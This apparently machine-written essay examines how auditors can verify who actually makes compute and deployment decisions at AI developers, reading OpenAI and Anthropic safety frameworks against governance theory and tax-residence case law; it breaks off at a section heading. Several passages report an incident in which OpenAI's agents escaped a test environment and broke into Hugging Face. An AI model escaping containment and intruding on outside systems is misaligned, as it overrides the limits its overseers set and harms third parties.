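# Verifying where AI developers' compute and deployment decisions are actually made

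## What it means to say where a decision is made

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, on which risks they test for and who decides what to do about the results. A framework may give the decision to release a model to the chief executive, a group of senior staff or a committee of the board. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute on the largest developers, now requires a company to write such a framework, publish it, comply with it, and describe in it the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out.

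Rules like these work by giving someone a duty. The statute places its duties on the "large frontier developer", roughly a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company then uses its framework to assign particular duties to a person or a committee. At either step, the duty can go to someone who doesn't make the relevant decision. Suppose a committee has the duty to weigh the risks of a release, but an executive outside it, who has no such duty, has already chosen the launch date and the conditions. The committee then has nothing left to decide, but an auditor who checks only that it met will not notice the problem.

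### Compute and deployment

Compute allocation is the division of a developer's computing capacity among training new models, research, safety work and serving the users of existing models. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour. At a hypothetical company, training one model on 50,000 processors for 90 days takes 108 million GPU-hours, while a safety team with 500 processors over the same period has 1.08 million, a hundredth as much. Someone chooses this ratio, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety research 20% of the computing power it had then secured was a promise about such a choice.

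Deployment means making a model available for use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a deployment decision as a choice about whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. A developer may release a model gradually, restrict who can use it, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. If the risk still looks too high after a first round of safeguards, the developer can add more and test again, hold the release, or withdraw a model it has already released.

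Deployment can also be internal. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". They report that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A developer can use a model internally at any stage of its safety preparation, even before adding the refusals and restrictions that outside users encounter. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little public evidence about actual practice, so their account of weaker internal safeguards mostly describes what could happen rather than what has been observed. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still found that outsiders know far less about internal deployment decisions than about external ones, and they list the governance of internal deployment decisions as an open problem.

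A rule about "deployment" may not cover a company's internal use of a model. In California's statute, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party. The statute mentions internal use separately, requiring a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, a committee with the power to approve "deployment" in the statute's sense might therefore have no say over that period. Anyone checking a company's rules has to find out which meaning the company intended.

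Companies allocate compute before they decide on deployment, and the allocation can leave little for the later decision to settle. For example, a company might decide in January to give most of its capacity to one large model and very little to the team that tests for dangerous abilities, and to reserve processors from September onwards to serve the finished product. When the review committee meets in August, it has only one model to consider, few test results, and expensive hardware that will sit idle if it delays the release. Nobody has broken a rule, and the committee can still refuse, but whoever drew up the January plan has determined which model it can consider and how much it can know about that model, and has made refusal more expensive.

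### One decision, several steps

A single decision is a sequence of steps, and different people may control different steps. The standard division comes from *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), which distinguishes initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring the performance of the people responsible and rewarding them accordingly). The same people usually initiate and implement, and Fama and Jensen call those two steps decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control.

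Fama and Jensen consider organisations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, and so may act against the interests of the people who do. They hypothesise that such organisations survive partly by separating the management of each decision from its control. One person can manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive rights to do both for the same decision. Fama and Jensen were concerned with owners' money, but their reasoning also applies fairly directly to risks that fall on the public, because the team that wants to launch a model bears only a small part of the harm if the launch goes badly.

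For AI developers, it helps to divide the sequence into more steps, because assessment and hardware supply can each change a decision, and senior people sometimes step in after everyone else has finished. The entries below describe typical activities rather than any one company.

| Step | Releasing a model | Dividing compute |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A product team asks to launch | Research leads bid for processors |
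| Assess | Testers measure dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards | Planners compare the bids with the capacity available |
| Approve | A committee or executive agrees, refuses or sets conditions | An executive signs the plan for the quarter |
| Supply resources | Infrastructure staff assign processors to serve the model | Staff set each team's quota |
| Carry out | Engineers switch on access | Teams run their jobs |
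| Override | A senior person reverses the outcome or brings it forward | A senior person moves processors to another team mid-quarter |

"Where was this decided?" can mean three things. It can mean which company in a corporate group made the decision, and under which country's law. It can mean which person or body made it, such as the board, a committee or the chief executive. Or it can mean at what stage the outcome became fixed.

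An answer can be true in one sense and still mislead in another. "The board of the American parent company approved the release" identifies the entity and the body, but omits that the January compute plan had already left the board with one realistic option. The entity can also be misidentified. California counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, when deciding whether a developer is large, but the duties fall on the legal person that trained the model. If one company in a group trains the model and managers employed by another decide when to release it, the duties fall on a different company from the one whose managers make the decision.

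### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, different people can hold the two because of differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart. He can therefore have real authority even if nobody is conspiring and she is not lazy.

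Put a board in the place of the superior and its managers in the place of the subordinate (Aghion and Tirole offer this pairing as one of their own examples). Several projects are possible, and at first they all look alike to everyone. Each would bring some profit to the board and some private benefit to the managers, such as career prospects or an easier life. Both sides investigate. With probability E the board learns what every project is worth, and with probability 1 − E it learns nothing. The managers learn everything with probability e. More effort raises these probabilities and costs more. The board then decides:

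- If the board knows the options, it picks the one it prefers, whatever the managers suggest. This happens with probability E.
- If the board does not know and the managers do, the managers propose their own favourite and the board accepts it. This happens with probability (1 − E)e.
- If neither side knows, nothing goes ahead, because a blind pick could turn out very badly. This happens with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

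Suppose a board is fully informed about one question in five, so E = 0.2, and its managers nearly always know their subject, so e = 0.9. The board chooses for itself 20% of the time. The managers' proposal prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. The company's charter would still be accurate in assigning all of these decisions to the board.

How much that matters depends on how closely the board's and managers' preferences align. Aghion and Tirole represent this with a congruence parameter, α, which in a simple version of the model is the chance that both prefer the same project. If α is 0.9, an informed board would have chosen differently in few of the 72% of cases that the managers decide. If α is 0.5, it would have chosen differently in half of them, or 36% of all cases.

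An approval rate alone cannot distinguish a board that examines most proposals and usually agrees from one that leaves most of them unexamined. Aghion and Tirole suggest that one could measure real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. With E = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the board in the example accepts 90% of proposals, because it accepts all of those it does not understand and half of the rest. A far more diligent board, with E = 0.8, also accepts 90% if its managers share its preferences seven times out of eight.

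E and e also vary with circumstances. The board investigates more when it has more at stake and when it trusts the managers less. It investigates less when it oversees many activities at once. Aghion and Tirole show that a well-run firm will choose to be somewhat overloaded, because subordinates have more reason to take initiative when their superior is busy. Urgency also reduces investigation. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking shortens an already short selling period, so the superior checks only briefly, or approves without checking if she trusts the subordinate enough. A developer racing a competitor to market is in a similar position.

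Managers also have some say over what the board knows. Suppose they hold information that would make the board's own inquiries easier. If they share it, the board is more likely to choose for itself, in which case the managers can expect a fraction β of the benefit from their favourite project, where β measures how well the board's preferred choice suits them. If they withhold it, they have a chance e of getting the full benefit. They therefore gain from sharing only if β is greater than e, and they have less to gain the better they know the subject, because e is then higher. In the example, e = 0.9, so the managers will volunteer the information only if the board's choices suit them almost perfectly.

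These results rest on strong assumptions. Each side learns everything or nothing. There is one board and one team of managers, and in the basic version the managers do not respond to money. Most important for AI, any project the managers would propose leaves the board at least as well off as doing nothing, so an ignorant board can safely approve it. That is plainly not guaranteed for an AI model with dangerous abilities. Aghion and Tirole address this harder case in a footnote. If one of the serious candidates would do the board real harm, and the managers have evidence the board can verify, the board can withhold approval until it has seen evidence that rules the harmful option out. The board still does not choose the project, but its approval now means that the harmful option has been ruled out. This seems the more useful picture of a safety committee, and it makes the committee's protection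 depend largely on whether it receives results it can check or only assurances from the people who want to launch.

In the model, closer supervision discourages managers, because they put less effort into proposals that the board may overrule. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with situations where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, and where closer supervision simply improves behaviour. Whether a team ran the tests that its framework prescribes is a question of this second kind. The loss of initiative is therefore a reason to leave product design alone, but a poor argument against checking compliance.

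### Why the chart and the work drift apart

Aghion and Tirole explain why a board may lose control of decisions it would like to make, but not why an organisation would set up a committee that nobody expects to decide much. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the classic source on this question, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) separate an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from its day-to-day work. They argue that organisations often adopt the structure because law, public opinion and professional custom treat it as a sign of a responsible organisation. Having the right offices brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve the work.

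General rules fit particular cases badly. An organisation that strictly enforced its formal structure would slow its work and create a public record of every inconsistency. Organisations usually avoid this through what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the formal structure, coordinate the work informally, and inspect how the two relate only rarely or ceremonially. Organisations in the same industry therefore tend to have similar formal structures but quite different practices. If this holds for AI developers, a strong resemblance between two companies' safety frameworks is weak evidence that the companies behave alike.

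Meyer and Rowan do not treat any of this as deceit. They call the confidence that keeps such an organisation running "in no way fraudulent", because people who assume good faith in each other do a lot of unwritten work to make things work. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall, but they predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection and that outsiders will go along with it. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often find it easier to accept a credential than to examine what lies behind it.

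Meyer and Rowan's examples are schools, hospitals, government agencies and research units, whose output is hard to measure. They expect formal structure and actual work to stay closely aligned where customers can judge a product directly. An AI developer probably does both kinds of work. Customers quickly notice if a model is slow or stupid, but a safety review that prevented an accident looks much like one that did nothing. On Meyer and Rowan's theory, a gap between structure and work should therefore open first in safety. This extrapolates from an argument made in the 1970s, so it is a reason to look for a gap but isn't evidence about any particular company.

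### Delegation, rubber-stamping, bypass and decisions settled upstream

What people do therefore often differs from the charter, but the difference alone does not prove wrongdoing. Four patterns produce it, and an outsider who finds it still has to work out which of them is present.

In open delegation, whoever holds the right to decide passes it to someone else, within limits that others can know. A board might let a staff committee approve small updates to a model but keep major releases for itself. Fama and Jensen expect delegation in any complex organisation, because the knowledge needed for decisions is spread among people at many levels and is hard to transfer. Delegation may be complete, so that nobody can overrule the delegate, or the board may keep the power to step in afterwards. A superior may also delegate informally, by reviewing what matters to her and deliberately leaving the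 rest alone. Aghion and Tirole argue that this is not rubber-stamping, because she gives up her say by choice and uses it when a matter is important. None of these arrangements is a fault, provided the documents allow the transfer, the delegate stays within the limits, and no one person both proposes and approves the same release.

Rubber-stamping is formal approval by a body that did not weigh the decision. In the model, it is the sensible response of a board that knows little and trusts its managers, and for routine matters it does no harm. Timing alone can cause it. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them are usually forced to approve it. Whether rubber-stamping is a fault depends on what the approval was for. If a developer tells the public that a committee independently reviews the risks of each release, but the committee approves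 every release without reviewing them, the safeguard does not exist. The separation Fama and Jensen describe between managing and controlling a decision is also lost, since the same people now do both. The company might also have a legal problem in California, where the statute forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

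A bypass is a decision that took effect without the review or approval that the documents require. The best-known allegation of this kind in AI concerns an early test of GPT-4 in India. Unlike the other patterns, a bypass is always a procedural fault, even if the model turns out to be harmless or the reviewers would have agreed. If someone follows an emergency procedure set out in the documents, that is delegation rather than a bypass. If the reviewers approve a release after it has happened, their approval does not undo the bypass, because by then they were deciding whether to reverse a release, which is generally harder than preventing one.

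That cost also explains how people can settle a decision before the formal meeting without bypassing anyone. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project after it has begun, but does so only if the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a flawed release is worth 40 to the company if the flaw is moderate and 100 if it is serious. At the planning stage, changing course costs 10, so a board that learned of either flaw would act. Once the company has trained the model and promised it to customers, stopping costs 60, and the board acts only on the serious flaw. If further commitments raise the cost to 120, the board will approve the release in either case. Well-informed people at the meeting may weigh the matter honestly, and the record will show real deliberation, but the earlier commitments will have fixed the outcome months before.

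Developers must commit resources to a large model long before the test results arrive, so early commitment is not necessarily a fault. It becomes one when the people who made the commitment lacked the authority to decide on the release, or did not have to consider its risks, and the company still says the decision was made at the later meeting. A developer can avoid this by involving the reviewers while the compute plan is still open, or by keeping the cost of refusal down, for instance by having a use for the reserved processors that does not depend on the launch.

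## What developers' documents say about who decides

An auditor has to start with the company's own rules, because a decision can only bypass a review that some document requires. These rules are weak evidence of what happened inside the company, but they set the standard for judging it, and small differences in wording change what counts as a breach. OpenAI's rules deserve the closest reading because they name a final decision-maker and because California is suing OpenAI for, among other things, failing to follow its own policies.

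### OpenAI's two frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. It is the company's framework under California's statute and a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, the company said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

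| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | Unnamed staff run the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group judges the model's abilities and the remaining risk | Unnamed staff run the tests, and outside experts may contribute |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate" |
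| Who decides? | The chief executive "or a person designated by them" | Nobody named; a model "may be approved" |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board, "where necessary" | Nobody named; the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes |
| What triggers a review? | A new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address | External deployment of a model that the laws cover, and internal deployment "in some cases" |
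| What record does OpenAI promise? | The group's "decision and reasoning", and for major releases a public account of the reasons | A written justification for accepting the risk, and a report on the model |

The Governance Framework, which OpenAI offers as its framework under California's statute, refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. The only text that names a final decision-maker is therefore in a separate document. A lawyer could argue that the reference makes Appendix B part of the Governance Framework, or that it merely points to further reading. OpenAI could have avoided this ambiguity by copying the relevant page into the Governance Framework.

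Neither framework mentions the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviewed risky releases according to testimony in Musk v. Altman.

The text may also have changed since the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. In the July breach, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anyone checking a release has to use the version in force on the day it came out, which may not be the one on the website.

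### The advisers and the chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

Before a release under the Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests on the model and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed either of two danger thresholds. It can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Staff then write a Safeguards Report explaining how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work,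 and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose something else.

The SAG also makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This may matter more than many of the recommendations, because a model outside the framework never enters the process. But if a product team is wrongly sure that an update is minor and doesn't consult the SAG, the framework has no obvious step at which the group would find out.

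The framework also does not specify which team runs the tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A reorganisation would not in itself violate the framework, because it never assigned the tests to that team. An auditor would do better to ask who signed the last few Capabilities Reports and who those people answered to.

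The SAG's recommendations go to the chief executive or designee, who makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI adds that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", and explains that the group cannot "filibuster". This could mean only that the SAG cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation, in which case staff must still send it the report. It could also mean that the chief executive may leave the group out altogether. The word "filibuster" supports the first reading, as do the passages that require a report to the SAG on every covered model. On that reading, a release without a report to the SAG would bypass the group, but a release with a report and no recommendation would not. An auditor should therefore check the date of the report and the date of the recommendation separately.

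OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but its framework can be read as letting either the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or leadership decide whether that has happened. The framework makes the SAG responsible for assessing the safeguards, then lets leadership reject the group's recommendations. Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The release breaks the promise if the SAG's finding is decisive, but if the chief executive's own judgment is, anyone willing to state that the risk is acceptable can hardly break it.

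OpenAI promises to document the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. It promises no comparable internal record of the chief executive's decision. For major deployments it will publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", but that explanation need not mention that the advisers disagreed. The documents also don't require the chief executive to put it in writing when designating someone else to decide. They would allow a head of product to approve releases for a year, and an outsider could not tell from them that this had happened.

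The people who make these decisions also largely control the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary process, ending with the chief executive. A chief executive who found a review inconvenient could therefore openly abolish it, unless the board intervened.

### The Safety and Security Committee and the attorneys general

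OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above management, and OpenAI has described its power in several ways. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Two months later, the Preparedness Framework gave the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions and demand reports, but left the power to reverse a decision with the full board. The Governance Framework of 2026 adds that OpenAI will present material changes in that framework to the committee "for oversight", which is less than asking for its approval.

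OpenAI has reorganised so that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed a memorandum with OpenAI in October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general issued a statement alongside it. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that the office had investigated for a year and a half and negotiated extensively. It won concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. OpenAI also committed to stay in California.

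Of these aims, the one about safety depends mainly on the SSC. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, wrote in September that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions, including halting the release of models. The coalition calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, but accepts that the non-profit kept this responsibility. The word "supposedly" is apt because a right to approve and a right to halt work differently in practice. Suppose management decides on Monday to release a model on Thursday, and the committee next meets a week later. If the committee must approve releases, the model waits. If it can only halt them, the model goes out on Thursday unless somebody tells the committee in time and it acts between meetings. A right to halt comes close to a right to approve only if management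 must notify the committee before each release. The Preparedness Framework contains no such duty, so an auditor would look for one in the memorandum or the committee's charter, and then look for the notices themselves.

The committee's membership also needs checking. The Preparedness Framework describes it as a committee of "the OpenAI Board of Directors", but the Governance Framework describes it as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so its members are now directors of the non-profit. Their independence from the company depends partly on how many of them also sit on the corporation's board, where they would have helped to make the plans they are reviewing. The older Preparedness Framework also says that "the Board may reverse a decision", which is unclear since the reorganisation because "the Board" could mean either the Foundation's board or the corporation's.

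The attorneys general gained commitments they can hold OpenAI to, in addition to their ordinary powers. Bonta has since used those ordinary powers. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face breach, naming the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Under the Governance Framework, however, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI statute, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The framework does not assign the chief executive's final decision to any of these four legal entities.

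The clearest example is the Irish company, whose board is supposed to oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI promises to show the board material changes to the framework, but doesn't promise to send it the papers on any particular release. Unless OpenAI sends those papers anyway, the directors are overseeing other people's decisions using information that others choose to give them.

### What sets off a review

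The Preparedness Framework ties most of its reviews to deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major changes such as letting customers retrain a model, and updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. It also covers important agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially extend what AI can do. How much internal use this covers depends on what counts as a substantial extension. The rules are looser before deployment, when OpenAI will choose a checkpoint to review if its own forecasts suggest that the model may pose a severe risk during development.

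The Hugging Face breach happened at this earlier stage, while the agents were running on experimental models under test. California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The state makes these allegations on information and belief, and no court has ruled on them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's response that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. To prove the allegation about internal policies, the state will presumably have to show which policy required what before a test, and a framework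 built around deployment may not help much.

OpenAI's Astra model raises a similar problem of dates. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it had no models at the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. It announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The expectation was a forecast, so OpenAI broke no promise if it did not update the framework first. But the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An auditor could test compliance by comparing the date on which OpenAI specified them with the log of Astra's training runs.

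Since the breach, OpenAI has been extending review to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. If it adopts such a rule, review will happen closer to when the company commits its computing power, while changing course is still fairly easy.

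OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. It describes "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage", which is a rule an auditor can test. It also states that determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". If OpenAI staff made 20 such determinations in a year and took three to the group, an auditor would find 17 breaches had the post said "must be reviewed", but finds none under "may be reviewed", and the company can truthfully say that it has a process for consulting its advisers. The wording also doesn't specify who chooses which determinations the group reviews. If the team that wants to move ahead chooses them, the group's judgment protects mainly against risks that the team was already worried about.

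A blog post probably doesn't override the framework, under which the SAG still receives a report on every covered deployment. The looser wording matters most for determinations the framework doesn't cover, which likely include many decisions made during research.

OpenAI's rule for lowering its safeguards is tighter. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but "only if" this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, its safeguards stay more protective than the other company's, and it publicly acknowledges the change. Anyone can check whether it has met the last condition.

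### Anthropic's policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has revised repeatedly. An earlier version committed the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer and a process for staff to report possible breaches to that officer anonymously. Anthropic then rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, so the earlier version is the standard only for decisions made while it applied.

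Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, concerns the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that elects some of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic, the trust may now request an external review of the company's Risk Reports. The trust also approves the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

All three changes affect what the trust knows, but none lets it stop a release. They are still useful because, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a better-informed board gains real authority even if its formal rights stay the same, and a trust that can appoint directors can act on what it learns. OpenAI's arrangement is formally stronger in that its committee can reportedly halt a release, but weaker in that the committee has no stated right to bring in outside reviewers.

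The wording again limits the trust's new powers. The trust can "request" a review, and an auditor would want to know whether Anthropic has ever declined or delayed one. The company proposes the reviewers and the trust accepts or rejects them, so if the trust never rejects anyone, the company is still choosing the reviewers. A fairly small set of records, covering requests, rejected reviewers and briefing dates, would settle most of this.

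### What the documents contain about compute

OpenAI's two frameworks contain almost nothing about how the company divides its computing power. The Governance Framework mentions compute only as a legal threshold for deciding which models a law covers. The Preparedness Framework comes closest when it makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework, with further work on safeguards as the example. The SAG may also recommend longer-term investments that it thinks future models will need. Neither document states who divides processors between training, safety work and customers, who can appeal, or what record anyone keeps. Neither requires OpenAI to tell the SSC that it has cut the testers' share.

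A safety measure can itself require a large allocation of compute. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced after the Hugging Face breach, adds about 20% in computing overhead. For the hypothetical training run of 108 million GPU-hours described earlier, that would be about 22 million GPU-hours, or 20 times what the safety team in that example had for the whole period. Somebody at OpenAI approved this kind of overhead, and that approval could be withdrawn. The published rules suggest that the chief executive or a designee makes this decision, but the only basis for that reading is the word "resourcing".

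Anthropic's published goals have a related weakness. In April 2026 the company reported that it had achieved its goal of launching "moonshot R&D projects" in safety, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. A company can launch a project with ten processors or ten thousand. Unless a goal specifies an amount of compute, meeting it reveals little about how the company divides its resources among projects.

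### How the industry's frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on practice in other dangerous industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, mostly as the research organisation SaferAI sees it. For each company on each criterion, the paper gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

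Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, which was 54% overall and 75% for governance. The gap between median and ceiling was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks, which suggests that most companies could do much better by copying provisions competitors have already published.

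Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's Appendix B does better on this, though it has other gaps. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero.

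The scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its text. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. A company with careful habits and a short policy would score badly. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and readers who doubt that AI companies should resemble nuclear operators will give the low totals less weight. The comparisons between companies are more robust because the same criteria applied to every company. But the study predates both Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's Governance Framework, so its scores do not describe either company's current text.

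Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear explanation. Without a log of changes, an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic's policy page has a dated log, and OpenAI promises to publish one within 30 days of any material update to its Governance Framework.

### Turning a paragraph into tests

Most framework paragraphs are too loose for an auditor to mark true or false as they stand. The passage on accepting risk in the Governance Framework is a good one to practise on. OpenAI states there that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may be approved for internal use and deployed. The company documents a justification, including foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold", and draws on recommendations from the SAG and outside experts. For one model, released on one day, this yields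 six statements:

1. OpenAI had a written justification for accepting the model's risks before the first outside user gained access.
2. The justification compares the remaining risk with an acceptable level for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. (OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability in these three areas, and treats its work on a fourth, harmful manipulation, as exploratory.)
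3. The justification names at least one foreseeable condition under which it would cease to hold.
4. The SAG made a recommendation about this model before the author completed the justification.
5. The person who approved the release was the chief executive, or held a designation from the chief executive on that day.
6. If staff used the model internally before the release, someone had approved that use before it began.

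Only the third statement comes straight from the text. The first adds a deadline that OpenAI never wrote down, since a justification drafted a week after launch would still be documented. The second states a comparison that the passage only implies. The fourth depends on whether "as available and appropriate" qualifies the outside experts alone or the SAG as well. The fifth draws on Appendix B of the other framework, and the sixth holds only if "may be approved" means somebody has to approve. An auditor should agree on these readings with the company before opening any files, because afterwards both sides will know which reading favors them.

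## How tax, data protection and financial rules test where decisions are made

Courts, data protection regulators and bank supervisors have all had to work out whether a decision was made by the person or office named in a company's papers. Tax courts have been doing this the longest, because a company that can choose where its decisions appear to be made can often choose how much tax it pays. Their judgments describe the evidence in detail and explain why the judges believed some of it and rejected the rest.

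### Central management and control

British courts ask where the "central management and control" of a company incorporated abroad actually lies. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, settled this test in *De Beers v Howe* in 1906. Lord Justice Newey described the case in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020).

The House of Lords held that De Beers resided in Britain, although its head office, mines and general meetings were in South Africa and it sold its diamonds for delivery there. Some directors also lived in South Africa, and some board meetings took place there. The company argued that it resided only where it was registered. But most of its directors lived in England, and at their London meetings they decided almost everything important except the running of the mines. They negotiated with the diamond syndicates, chose how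 to use the profits and appointed directors. They also controlled spending, apart from running costs such as wages and a limited sum that directors in Kimberley could spend. Lord Loreburn called residence "a pure question of fact", which a court should answer by looking at how the company did business and not by interpreting its rules.

The spending limit is the closest parallel to a limit on compute allocation. If a subsidiary's managers can assign up to 500 processors without asking anyone, they have some discretion, but whoever set the limit controls any larger allocation.

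Where a company does its work matters much less than where its most important decisions are made. In *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), the High Court of Australia traced this rule to an 1876 English case about the Calcutta Jute Mills Company. The company's mills, money and account books were all in India, where a firm of managers had entire control of the works. The English court still treated the company as resident in England, because its directors met and made the most important decisions there. On that reasoning, the address of a data centre is poor evidence of who allocates its processors.

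In a later case, Unit Construction v Bullock (1960), the directors of three Kenyan subsidiaries stood aside while the parent company's board in London ran the businesses, although the subsidiaries' constitutions required local management. The House of Lords held that all three were resident in Britain for tax. Viscount Simonds said that a company's residence depends on where it is actually managed, not where it "ought to be managed", even if the arrangement is irregular or unlawful. This is close to a bypass, except that the court only had to find out who was managing the companies, not whether anyone was at fault.

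### Wood v Holden: an ill-informed decision is still a decision

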